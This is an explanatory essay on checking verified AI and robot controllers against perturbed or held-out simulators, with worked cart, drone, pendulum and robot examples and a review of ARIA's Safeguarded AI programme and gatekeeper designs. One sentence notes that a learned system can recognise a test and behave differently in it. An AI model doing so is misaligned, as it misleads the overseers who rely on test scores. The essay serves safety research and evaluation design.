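# Testing verified AI controllers on perturbed or held-out simulators to expose errors in the world model

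## What a verified controller guarantees, and why to score it in a separate simulator

A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors, brakes or valves. A verified controller comes with a proof that the machine will stay safe, or that the probability of it becoming unsafe is at most some limit. The proof has to be about a mathematical object, so it applies to a world model, a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. The guarantee holds for the physical machine only as far as the model is accurate. The controller may still behave well where the model is wrong, but the proof is no reason to expect it.

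One way to look for errors in the world model is to run the finished controller in a second simulator that was not used in the proof and count how often the controller fails. This test is hard to design well because the second simulator has its own errors, and because a developer who knows what the test contains can fit the controller to it.

### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides this sort of guarantee into three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs change its environment. The safety specification states, in terms of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the program or procedure that shows, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

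Suppose a warehouse cart must not hit a wall. Its distance from the wall is d metres, and its speed is v metres per second. In the world model, the cart has a top speed of 4 m/s, exact sensors, and brakes that act instantly and slow it by exactly 4 m/s every second. The specification is that d stays above zero. The controller applies full brakes as soon as d falls to v²/8 + 0.2 and holds them until the cart stops.

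A cart that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is v²/8. During braking, d and v²/8 both shrink by v metres per second, so the difference between them stays at 0.2 and the cart stops 20 cm from the wall. This holds for every speed up to 4 m/s, provided the cart starts farther from the wall than its braking distance. The proof therefore covers infinitely many runs, which testing could not do.

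It also covers a cart whose speed and route come from a neural network that nobody understands. The braking rule can let the network's commands through while there is room to stop, and override them otherwise. A component that passes on another system's actions only when they are verifiably safe in the world model is called a gatekeeper. Using a gatekeeper lets the framework apply to an AI system regardless of how it was built.

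If the floor is wet, the brakes slow the cart by only 3 m/s every second. At full speed the controller still starts braking 2.2 m from the wall, but the cart now needs 2.67 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof assumed that the brakes slow the cart by 4 m/s every second, which is false on a wet floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if someone built it successfully:

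- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned model that generates causal models with probabilities attached. People can test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
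- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world.

If colleagues have reviewed the cart's model, it is at about level 3. The model is readable, but an auditor who reads "4 m/s every second" may see nothing odd in it. The scale ranks models on the assumption that they succeed, so whether they do has to be checked separately. The level 2 check, which compares the learned model with other people's models, comes closest to the kind of outside test needed for the wet floor.

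### Four places to score

Scoring the cart in the world model itself is easiest, but it can't show whether the model has the right brake strength, because the simulator reads that figure from the same line of the same file as the proof. A million simulated runs there will produce no collisions, even on the day of the wet floor, because the proof already covers every run. The runs can still show that the program on the cart differs from the one the verifier checked, or that the cart is so cautious that it blocks the aisle, which the specification allows.

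A perturbed simulator is one whose parameters, noise or faults the scorer has changed without telling the entrant how. Suppose the scorer draws the braking rate at random between 2.5 and 5. From full speed, the cart survives only if the rate is at least 3.64, so it crashes in about 45% of full-speed stops. This result is useful because it shows which assumption is weak and how much error the controller can absorb. But it depends on the scorer's choice of range. With draws between 3.7 and 5, the same cart would pass every time, and a crash at 2.5 means little if no warehouse floor is that slippery. A perturbed simulator also cannot expose errors in anything that isn't a parameter. If its brakes always act immediately, varying the braking rate will not show what happens when they act late.

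The scorer needs a held-out simulator, one that the entrant did not use to build the world model, train the controller or verify it. Such a simulator can expose a missing mechanism as well as a wrong number. For example, another team working from its own measurements might well have included a 0.1-second delay before the brakes take effect. In that simulator, the cart rolls 0.4 m further before it begins to slow, and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. But if both teams took the braking rate from the same manufacturer's data sheet and it is wrong, their simulators will share the error and the test will miss it. When the simulators disagree, someone still has to measure the brakes to find out which one is wrong.

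Tests on the physical cart include the wet patches, the worn pads, the delay and anything else both teams forgot. But physical trials are slow, and people run them in conditions they consider safe, which tends to leave out the most informative cases. Even if 300 stops all succeed, we can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that a million safe miles by a self-driving car support an estimate of its failure rate only in the same operating conditions. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

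The same authors rank methods of verification on a scale that runs to 10. They put randomized testing at level 3 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and they hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. That ranking seems right for tests used as evidence that a system is safe. A clean score in any simulator is weak evidence, and weaker still for a learned system that can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Scoring a verified controller outside its world model has the narrower purpose of finding a counterexample to the model. The proof already covers the controller's behaviour inside the model, and a single crash outside it is enough to start an investigation.

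### What an imperfect model costs

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage. Let the specification cover n steps of time, and let the world model be wrong with probability at most e at each step. A policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as the cart's braking rule) that provably meets the specification in the model will then meet it in the real world with probability at least

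(1 − e)ⁿ.

The reasoning is short. If the model is right at all n steps, the real run is one of the runs that the proof covers, and so it is safe. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − e again, and multiplying over n steps gives the formula. (If e limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, whatever went before, the multiplication is not valid and the safe figure is 1 − ne, which is slightly lower.)

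With e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.905, so a controller whose model is right 9,999 times in 10,000 could still fail in almost one run in ten. If the cart makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. After 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the bound falls to 0.37. To get a bound of 0.999 over 1,000 steps, the developer would need an e of about one in a million.

A stronger proof barely improves the real-world guarantee. Suppose the verifier had shown only that the policy fails in the model with probability at most p. The real-world bound then becomes (1 − e)ⁿ − p, and tightening p from one in ten thousand to one in a billion raises it only from 0.9047 to 0.9048. Once p is small, almost all the remaining risk that can be reduced comes from e.

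The formula gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model often does no harm. Brakes that are stronger than the model assumes violate it at every step but only make the cart safer. A more serious limitation is that the formula, with its single small e, suits errors that occur afresh at each step, such as sensor glitches, whereas many modelling errors persist. The assumed braking rate, for example, is either right or wrong from the start. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, most of the risk comes at the first hard stop, and running longer adds little. But every cart that relies on the same figure shares the error, so a whole fleet can fail at once in wet weather.

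A verifier cannot supply e, the probability that the world differs from the model, because it takes the model as given. Estimating e requires comparing the model with something else. A score from a separate simulator provides evidence from such a comparison, but a crash rate under perturbations that the scorer picked is not an estimate of e.

### The objection that the world is too complex

All this assumes that someone can write a world model worth testing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model this well even in principle, for instance because chaotic dynamics magnify small errors until prediction fails. They mainly reply that a world model should represent its own uncertainty and that the verifier should account for it, so that a more uncertain model yields a weaker guarantee.

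A world model can assign probabilities to possible behaviours, or it can list a set of them without saying how likely each one is and require the proof to hold for all of them. The authors recommend the second approach for modelling people, because nobody can model them both accurately and legibly. The set of dynamics that a guarantee covers is its declared range. A world model is conservative if it covers such a range, so that the proof must hold even in the worst case.

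For the cart, a conservative world model might allow any braking rate from 3 to 5. The controller must then start braking 2.87 m from the wall at full speed, and the wet floor no longer causes a crash. There is a price: on a dry floor, where the rate really is 4, the cart stops 87 cm from the wall when 20 would have done. Widen the range far enough and the cart hardly moves. (Whether a scoring rule can make honest caution of this kind worth a developer's while is a problem of its own.)

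The reply works well for uncertainty that the developer knows about but less well for the rest, since a model can include uncertainty only about quantities that someone thought of. With both the wet floor and the added tenth of a second of brake delay, the conservative cart hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s, because its declared range covers braking rates but not delay.

The authors also argue that any AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This shows at most that accurate prediction can exist somewhere, perhaps inside a neural network at level 1 of their own scale, not that people could audit such a model or that a verifier could handle it. They further point out that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false,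 and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems correct, and it is also the best argument for testing the model separately, since once an assumption is explicit, outsiders can look for cases where it fails.

### ARIA's programme and the falling cost of proofs

The most ambitious attempt to put the framework into practice began at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that the most capable AI models help experts write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass verification. Only a system with a checked proof would be deployed. Because the world models were the "root of trust" for everything else, teams of humans would have to audit them, and monitors would watch during operation for data that did not fit them.

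The plan answered the complexity objection partly by limiting its applications. Dalrymple looked for ones that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", such as balancing an electricity grid, and avoided areas where scientists lacked a shared understanding or where small differences in starting conditions dominated the outcome. One arm of the programme would demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller with proved safety bounds that also outperformed uncertified rivals, and separate application teams would judge it on benchmarks they had built themselves. This arrangement makes the judges independent but leaves open whether their simulator would also be independent of the world model. If they scored the controller in the same model it was verified against, they would find none of that model's errors.

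The demonstration never took place in that form. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning arm because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably supply the needed abilities anyway. ARIA widened the toolkit's scope beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and other areas, with a formally verified firewall as the leading idea for a first demonstration. Ammann, the programme's next director, confirmed the new course in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*. The initial focus is cybersecurity, with controllers for energy, transport or medical devices to follow as the tools mature. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than it once looked.

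Proofs have become much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI models suit this work because a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source software libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and had repaired bugs that years of testing had missed. Verification on this scale was impractical until recently. By Anthropic's account, people had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

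However, Kleppmann's safeguard covers only the proof. A checker rejects a bad inference, but it accepts a valid proof based on the wrong braking rate. Ammann describes the consequence for human reviewers: as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Claude's proofs also assume single-threaded programs for one family of processors, running in a model of the Linux operating system.

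Verified software shows what can go wrong outside such assumptions. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The proof was written in Lean, and the bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

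ARIA now funds attacks of this kind in advance. Under the open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate red team then tries to break each verified system. The red team can look for failures that the proof does not cover, much as a held-out simulator can include a brake delay that the cart's designers left out.

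## A drone whose true mass differs from the verified model

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) studied a close counterpart to the cart with a declared range of braking rates. They built one controller for a simulated drone that could weigh anything from 0.75 to 1.25 kg, and another for a drone of exactly 1 kg. They then changed the drone's true mass in simulation and checked whether each controller still succeeded as often as its guarantee required. The first controller always did, even at masses well outside its range, but the second fell short from some starting points.

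### Noise and unknown parameters

The drone flies along a line. Its state consists of a position p and a speed v, and at each time step the controller chooses a thrust u between −5 and 5. If a step lasts τ seconds and the drone has mass m, the next position and speed are

p′ = p + τv + τ²u/(2m)

v′ = v + τ(u − 0.1v)/m

plus some random noise from the wind. The 0.1v is drag.

The wind changes from step to step, and weather records show how often each strength occurs, so the model can describe it with probabilities. The mass stays the same throughout the flight, and nobody has data on how likely each value is. Uncertainty about the wind is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about the mass is called epistemic.

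Badings and colleagues use a conservative world model that gives the drone's mass a range without probabilities, because probabilities can hide failures at particular masses. Suppose the model instead treated mass like the wind, with every value in the range equally likely, and a controller crashed every drone lighter than 0.8 kg and no others. Those drones make up a tenth of the range, so the controller would have a calculated 90% chance of success, even though a 0.78 kg drone would crash every time.

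### How the method computes a guarantee

The drone has to reach a position of 8 or more by the twelfth step while keeping its speed below 10 in either direction. It has infinitely many possible states, so the method first divides the state space into a finite number of regions. Badings and colleagues divided positions from −10 to 14 and speeds from −10 to 10 into a grid of 24 by 20 equal regions. Everything outside the grid forms one more region, and entering it counts as failure.

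Each action is to aim for a target area in the grid. An action is available in a region only if a 1 kg drone in still air could reach the target from every point of that region in one step. In flight, the controller applies the thrust that would take such a drone to the target.

The real drone will usually miss its target, so the method has to bound the error. In a one-second step from rest, full thrust raises the speed of a 1 kg drone by 5, a 0.75 kg drone by 6.67 and a 1.25 kg drone by only 4. The method collects all such errors, for every mass in the range, every state in the region and every permitted thrust, and adds them to the target area. The resulting box contains every state the drone could reach in still air.

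The method represents the wind with random noise samples, 20,000 in this experiment. For each sample, it shifts the box by that noise and records where the box lands. Suppose that 12,000 of the shifted boxes lie wholly inside a certain region and another 5,000 partly overlap it. The drone must end up in the region in the first 12,000 cases and might do so in the other 5,000, so the probability of getting there is between about 0.6 and 0.85. The method then widens this interval slightly, because a finite sample can't determine a probability exactly.

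The regions, actions and intervals make up an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process gives, for each state and action, the exact probability of each possible next state. The interval version gives a lower and an upper limit instead, and the true probability may lie anywhere between them.

The last job is to find the policy with the best worst case. The calculation runs backwards from the deadline. Goal regions have the value 1 and failure has the value 0. With some number of steps left, any other region s has the value

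V(s) = max over actions, min over permitted probabilities P, of Σ P(s′)V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next region with one step fewer to go. Suppose that one action leads to the goal with a probability between 0.6 and 0.85, another does so with a probability between 0.65 and 0.7, and both otherwise lead to failure. The first may well be better, but its worst case is 0.6, so the policy takes the second and the region's value is 0.65.

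After twelve rounds, the value of each region is the guaranteed minimum probability that a drone starting there will reach the goal safely, for any mass within the range.

Because the intervals are estimated from samples, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. If each limit fails with probability at most β, and there are L regions and M actions, all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − 2βLM. With 480 regions and 480 actions, 99% confidence would need a β of about two in a hundred million. Even a β this small raises each upper limit by only about 0.02 here, because the method adds √(ln(1/β)/2N) for N samples.

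### Varying the true mass

Badings and colleagues reduced the wind almost to nothing so that any difference between the controllers would come from the mass. They built the baseline controller with the same method but fixed the mass at 1 kg, with no allowance for error. They simulated both controllers at many true masses and from every part of the grid. For each starting state, they compared the guaranteed probability of success with the share of simulated flights that succeeded, and counted the controller as unsafe if the simulated share was lower.

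The range-based controller had no unsafe starting states between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and this held well beyond that range. At the edge of the range, the baseline was unsafe from an average of 6% of starting states over ten repetitions. The baseline broke the speed limit in sample flights at 0.75 kg, where every push changed the drone's speed by a third more than the model predicted.

This 6% is a share of starting states, not a probability of crashing. From the other 94%, the baseline's guarantee still held with a 25% error in the mass. The controller measures the drone's position and speed at every step, so it can correct much of one step's error in the next. The failures probably come from states with no room for a correction, such as those close to the speed limit.

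A starting state with a guaranteed probability of zero can never be counted as unsafe, because no simulated probability is lower than zero, so a method that guaranteed nothing would score 100%.

A further test added a second unknown. The drone's mass could vary by 10% either way, and the strength of a spring-like force on it could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The range-based controller was again safe throughout the declared range, but the baseline was not.

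All these tests used a perturbed simulator that kept the world model's equations and changed one or two numbers. The results are good evidence that the mathematics and the code are right, and they show the harm done by ignoring the mass. But the tests could not have exposed a mechanism missing from the equations, such as a motor that responds late.

Comparing guaranteed with simulated probabilities can also reveal overconfidence about the noise. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test on a more detailed drone model, with six state variables and turbulence. One controller came from an ordinary Markov decision process, which took the frequencies in the noise samples as exact probabilities, and the other came from an interval version. Over 10,000 simulated flights, the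 first controller succeeded much less often than its guarantee required, while the second met its guarantee at every sample size. The first probably fell short because a policy optimised on raw frequencies favours actions that happened to look good in the sample.

### What the margin says about excess caution

A proof for masses from 0.75 to 1.25 kg does not cover a drone of 0.7 kg. If the controller still meets its guarantee at that mass, either the guaranteed probabilities were lower than they needed to be, or the controller kept farther from the limits than the declared range required. The extra margin helps if the drone is lighter than expected, but nobody can rely on it, and it may have worsened performance inside the range. Developers scored on a count of unsafe states would have no reason to reduce the margin.

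The method is cautious partly because of how it builds its boxes. The error allowance covers every thrust from −5 to 5, including thrusts that the controller would not use for the action in question. In the example above, a light drone at full thrust overshoots its target speed by 1.67. The box also includes an error of 1.67 in the opposite direction, which could happen only at full reverse thrust. The method is also cautious because it counts every position outside the grid as a failure, although the specification limits only the drone's speed.

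The interval model is also conservative because it treats each transition separately, so the worst case can change at every step. It allows for a drone that weighs 0.75 kg in one step and 1.25 kg in the next, even though a real drone has one mass.

This effect can be large. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) measured it on simulated systems in which a few unknown parameters affect many transitions. In one, a Mars rover communicates with its controller over two unreliable satellite links. The chance that a message gets through depends on the rover's position, in a known way, and on the reliabilities of the two links, which are fixed but unknown. The standard approach estimates a separate interval for each transition probability. The paper's method keeps only the pairs of reliabilities that fit all the intervals, then uses them to compute tighter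 intervals.

From the same 100,000 simulated runs, the standard approach bounded the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.80. The new approach bounded it between 0.49 and 0.52, and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gain was smaller on an aircraft benchmark, where the range narrowed from 0.67–0.81 to 0.72–0.77. The results are still somewhat more conservative than necessary because finding the best policy for a single fixed but unknown set of parameters is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

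The approach can also expose errors in the world model. Suppose messages get through with probability 0.9r near the base and 0.6r far away, where r is the reliability of a single link. If the data put the first probability between 0.70 and 0.74, r must be between 0.78 and 0.82. If they put the second between 0.36 and 0.40, r must be between 0.60 and 0.67. No value of r fits both, so the assumed relation between distance and reception is probably wrong. Estimating a separate interval for each place would have hidden the conflict. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that when the model's structure is right, the probability of such a contradiction is at most a limit the analyst chooses in advance, which was 0.1% in their experiments. However, the check needs data from the real system, and a wrong model can still pass by chance or because there is too little data.

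Intervals also lose information because they bound the probability of reaching each region separately. Suppose that 80% of the boxes straddle the border between two safe regions, and the other 20% each overlap the same three unsafe regions. The chance of landing somewhere unsafe is then at most 20%. But neither safe region contains a whole box, so both have a lower limit of zero, and each unsafe region has an upper limit of 20%. The interval model therefore allows a 60% chance of landing somewhere unsafe. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also bounds the probability of reaching clusters of regions, which provably gives higher guarantees on the same grid.

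A finer grid often helps too. Badings and colleagues showed this with a building of five rooms, each with a radiator of uncertain output (within 10% of its nominal value according to the paper's main text, but within 20% according to its appendix). The controller had to keep every room between 18.5 and 23.5 °C for five hours. Refining the grid raised the guaranteed probability of doing so, but it also raised the computing time from under six seconds (15 by 25 regions per room) to eight minutes (70 by 100). Ignoring the uncertainty about the radiators would have cut the eight minutes to five.

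Modelling just two rooms together on the coarsest grid exhausted the computer's memory, so the team modelled each room alone and treated heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance. Since all the rooms should stay within the same five-degree range, a neighbour can be at most five degrees warmer or colder. The controller must therefore cope with neighbouring temperatures that jump between these extremes at every step, which never happens in real rooms.

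Refinement does not always remove the excess either. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) found no guarantee that making interval models ever finer leads to the best controller with no remaining error. They proved that this guarantee does hold for set-valued models, which can bound the probability of reaching a group of regions.

Without a simulation, it can be hard to tell whether a low guarantee reflects real danger or the method's caution. Badings and colleagues also applied their method to the automatic delivery of propofol, an anaesthetic, using a three-compartment model of the patient's body. Three of the patient's characteristics could vary by 10%, and the concentration in each compartment had to stay within limits for 20 steps of 20 seconds. The method found a controller with a good guarantee unless the third compartment started above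 about 8, although the limit there was 10. Perhaps no controller could keep such a patient safe, or perhaps the intervals were too wide to prove that one could. Simulating the controller from those starting points would help to show which. If it nearly always succeeded, the low guarantee would mostly reflect caution. The team did not report such runs, and did not vary the true parameters in simulation for the building or the patient as they had for the drone.

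### Policies certified for unseen environments

A declared range gives its extreme values as much weight as its middle. Where conditions vary from day to day, a developer may do better by sampling them. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), partly funded by ARIA, shows how to certify a policy for new environments from the same unknown distribution as a set of sampled ones. In its main example, a drone must fly past obstacles to a target in wind that differs each day, so each day is a new environment. The method needs only example flights from the sampled environments, whereas an earlier method for the same purpose, in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), needed full knowledge of each one.

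The team drew 600 simulated environments and used half of them to find a policy. For each of the other 300, they sampled up to a million flights, built an interval Markov decision process from them, and computed the policy's worst-case probability of success. The lowest of the 300 results was 0.71. From this they concluded, with 99% confidence, that the policy's success probability will fall below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new environments.

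The reasoning is like that for the cart's 300 successful stops, except that 99% confidence raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.5%. The published bound is looser still because it allows for some of the 300 results being too high. The policy fell below 0.71 in only 0.3% of the 1,000 new environments the team tried.

The developer can also accept more risk in exchange for a higher guaranteed level of success. Ignoring the five worst of the 300 environments raises that level, but it also raises the bound on the share of environments that fall below it to 5.2%. In the fresh environments, the measured share was 2.3%. Ignoring the ten worst raises the bound to 7.5%, and the measured share was 5.7%.

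Another benchmark shows that a guarantee can be valid but too low to be useful. An exploring vehicle had to cross a grid without losing contact with its controller for too long. A policy from the interval method had a guaranteed success probability of 0.78, while one from reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, had 0.0002. In fresh environments, the first policy fell below its guarantee 0.4% of the time and the second 0.3%, so comparing only how often the guarantees failed would slightly favor the useless second policy.

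A scorer has to test these certificates differently from those that cover a declared range. One clear failure at any mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg refutes a guarantee for that whole range. A guarantee for all but 2.7% of windy days allows some failures, and it applies only if future days resemble the sampled ones. To test it, the scorer has to draw winds from the distribution that the developer sampled, and draw enough of them to tell a 2.7% failure rate from, say, 5%. A scorer who draws from another distribution may learn a lot about the policy but cannot refute its certificate.

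More recent work does without a world model. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) compute certificates directly from test runs. Their example is a robot that must take five steps and may slip at each one with probability p. It succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 0.90 when p is 0.02 but 0.59 when p is 0.1. The certifier is not given this formula or the distribution of p across environments. It runs the robot 1,000 times in each of 250 environments, calculates a cautious lower limit on the success rate in each, and infers how often the success rate in a new environment will fall below any chosen level.

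The method also worked on harder problems, including two simulated legged robots whose mass and body size varied between environments. The team checked the certificates against ten million runs per problem, and every one held. On a grid-world task, the certificates were tighter than the 2024 method's with the same data, and the gap widened on a larger grid. The older method divides its permitted chance of error among all the transitions in the model, so its intervals widen as the model grows.

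The drawback is that outsiders have no model to inspect, because the assumptions are in the simulator and in the choice of environments to sample. If the simulator has no motor delay, the sampled environments have none either, and the certificate doesn't cover drones with motor delay.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the step from simulation to reality for future work. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) takes that step for systems with linear dynamics. Its certificates allow deployment conditions to differ from training conditions and bound how much the difference can reduce performance. Such a bound needs a figure for how far apart the two sets of conditions may be, which has to come from outside the training simulator, for example from measuring the model's errors against a second simulator and adding them to the model.

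## A pendulum, a wheeled robot and a quadruped: adding measured error to the model

A developer can measure a model's errors against a second simulator by running the two side by side and recording how far apart they end up. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, did this for a wheeled robot and a pendulum. They used software to build controllers that were correct for a few simple equations, but both controllers failed in a more detailed simulator. They then added the measured error to the equations and built new controllers, and both succeeded.

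The robot has Mecanum wheels, whose rims carry rollers that let it drive sideways as well as forwards. In the equations, it reaches any commanded velocity at once. It gets a new command every 0.3 seconds, so its position on each axis changes by

x′ = x + 0.3u,

where u is the commanded velocity, at most 1 m/s in either direction. Mass, friction and inertia do not appear. The robot had to cross an area of 3 m by 3 m to a target without touching an obstacle. In Gazebo, a robotics simulator that models forces and sensors, the controller drove it into one.

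The pendulum is a 1 m rod with a motor at its pivot. Its controller had to keep the angle between 0 and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and the speed below 0.25 radians per second in either direction. The angle left the permitted range when the controller ran in PyBullet, another physics simulator.

Neither simulator was used to build these first controllers, so both were held out, and each failure was a counterexample to the world model. Sangeerth and Jagtap show individual runs rather than failure rates, so the results prove that the equations are wrong somewhere important but not how often that error would cause a failure.

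### Measuring the gap and designing for it

Suppose the system is in state x and receives command u. Write f(x, u) for the next state according to the equations, and f̂(x, u) for the next state in the simulator. A simulation gap function γ is a limit on the difference between the two, and it can vary with the state and the command:

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u).

Each coordinate has its own error limit, γ. If the robot moves 0.30 m along one axis under the equations and 0.24 m in Gazebo, then γ for that axis must be at least 0.06 m for that position and command.

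Because a developer can start a simulator in any state, Sangeerth and Jagtap laid a fine grid over all the permitted positions and commands, ran one step from every grid point in both the equations and the simulator, and recorded the differences. They trained a small neural network as the gap function. At every grid point, its output had to be at least as large as the recorded difference and no larger than a ceiling, which they made as low as they could. For the robot, the ceiling was 0.11 m on one axis and 0.08 m on the other. In an earlier version of the method, *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) used a formula with a fixed form instead of a network, which makes the limits too high if the form fits the system poorly.

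The simulator might still differ more from the equations between grid points than at them. To cover those places, the method relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose that the difference changes by at most 1.03 m for every metre that the robot's position changes, and that every position is within 0.01 m of a grid point. The difference at any position is then at most 0.0103 m more than at the nearest grid point. A similar term covers commands that fall between grid values. A third term is necessary because the network's own output might dip between grid points. The whole allowance is

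L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + L₂ₓεₓ + L₂ᵤεᵤ.

Here εₓ is the greatest distance from any state to the grid, and εᵤ is the greatest distance from any command to the grid. L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ are the Lipschitz constants of the measured difference with respect to the state and the command.

In the resulting conservative world model, the state after each step may differ from the equations' prediction by up to γ plus the allowance. In the last section's drone model, the developers declared a range for the mass. Here the declared range applies directly to the next state, so it can cover the effects of mechanisms that nobody has identified.

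To find a controller for the widened model, Sangeerth and Jagtap used SCOTS, a program that divides the states into small cells. For a task like the pendulum's, such a program starts with all the cells in the permitted range and removes any cell from which no command keeps every possible next state inside the remaining cells. Each removal can make other cells unsafe, so the program repeats the process until there are no more cells to remove. From any remaining cell, the controller can keep the pendulum in range indefinitely, provided the gap function is correct.

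With the new controllers, the robot reached its target in Gazebo without a collision, and the pendulum stayed within its limits in PyBullet. Sangeerth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the pendulum's guaranteed region was smaller than before. A wider gap means more possible next states, so the program removes more cells.

In the 2024 experiment, the failed and successful runs started from different states. The paper explains that if both had started where the two regions overlap, both controllers would have coped, which would have hidden the difference between them. So part of the improvement is that the new controller comes with no guarantee for the difficult starting states. Withholding the guarantee is right if no controller could have managed those states, but the runs do not show that the new controller succeeded from a state where the old one had failed.

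### How much caution the allowance adds

Sangeerth and Jagtap give enough constants to work out the allowance for the wheeled robot. The grid distances are 0.01 for positions and 0.014 for commands, and the network's Lipschitz constant is 10. On the first axis, the allowance is

10 × √(0.01² + 0.014²) + 1.03 × 0.01 + 1.01 × 0.014 ≈ 0.172 + 0.010 + 0.014 ≈ 0.197 m.

(The paper lists three constants for the measured difference where there should be four, and two of them have the same label. The last constant in the sum could therefore be 1.03 instead of 1.01, but the total would still be about 0.197 m.)

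The allowance is larger than the fitted gap of 0.11 m. Where the network's output is at its maximum, the two add up to 0.307 m, while the robot can move at most 0.3 m in one step. In this world model, a robot told to drive 0.3 m forwards could end up anywhere from just behind its starting point to 0.61 m ahead of it. No controller could guarantee progress along that axis there.

Little of this caution reflects real disagreement between Gazebo and the equations. The largest term, 0.172 m, only guards against dips in the network's output, and a constant limit would not need it. The measured difference is at most 0.11 m at the grid points and can rise by at most about 0.024 m between them, so a constant limit of 0.134 m is valid everywhere on that axis. The network's limit is never below 0.197 m, which makes it looser than the constant at every position and command, although the network's flexibility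 was meant to make it tighter.

The published limits for the 2024 pendulum are harder to reconcile with its results. One step lasts 0.005 seconds and the speed is at most 0.5 radians per second, so the pendulum can turn by at most 0.0025 radians per step. The tightest limit on the error in its angle is about 0.0048 radians per step and hardly varies from state to state. If an error of that size pushed the same way at every step, the pendulum would leave its range whatever the motor did, so a worst-case guarantee is impossible with that limit. Yet Sangeerth and colleagues show a region that has one. The synthesis may have used only the fitted part of the gap, which is at most 0.0012 radians. A controller could then exist, but the guarantee would no longer cover states between the grid points.

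Making the pendulum's grid five times finer reduced the limit on its speed error from 0.203 to 0.056 radians per second, but it took 25 times as many states because the system has two state variables. The wheeled robot has two position coordinates and two command coordinates, so halving all the spacings would take 16 times as many grid points. Data collection and training for the original grid already took about a day and a half.

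### When a simulator stops being held out

Gazebo and PyBullet were no longer held-out simulators when the second pair of controllers ran in them, because the developers had measured each simulator's behaviour across the whole range of states and built the results into the world model. Another run there could still expose a bug in the synthesis, or a difference between grid points that the Lipschitz constants had failed to cover, but not an error in the simulator itself. If Gazebo's wheels grip better than real ones, for example, the measured gap may be too small for a real floor, and the new controller will still pass in Gazebo. Sangeerth and Jagtap expect their controllers to work on physical machines if the simulator closely resembles reality, which would need a separate check. They leave physical tests for later.

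The same would happen if the warehouse cart's designers learned of the brake delay from the other team's simulator and added it to their world model. The model would improve and the new cart would pass, but that would be much weaker evidence than passing at the first attempt, because the designers would have changed the model to match that simulator.

Developers can overfit to a held-out test without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) deals with the equivalent problem in statistics, where analysts set some data aside to check their conclusions. If they choose each new hypothesis after seeing how the last one did on those data, they can easily end up fitting the data they set aside. The paper also gives an algorithm that provably avoids this problem while checking many such hypotheses on the same data. The simplest protection for a scorer is to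 let developers measure the gap in one simulator and to score them in another that they have never run.

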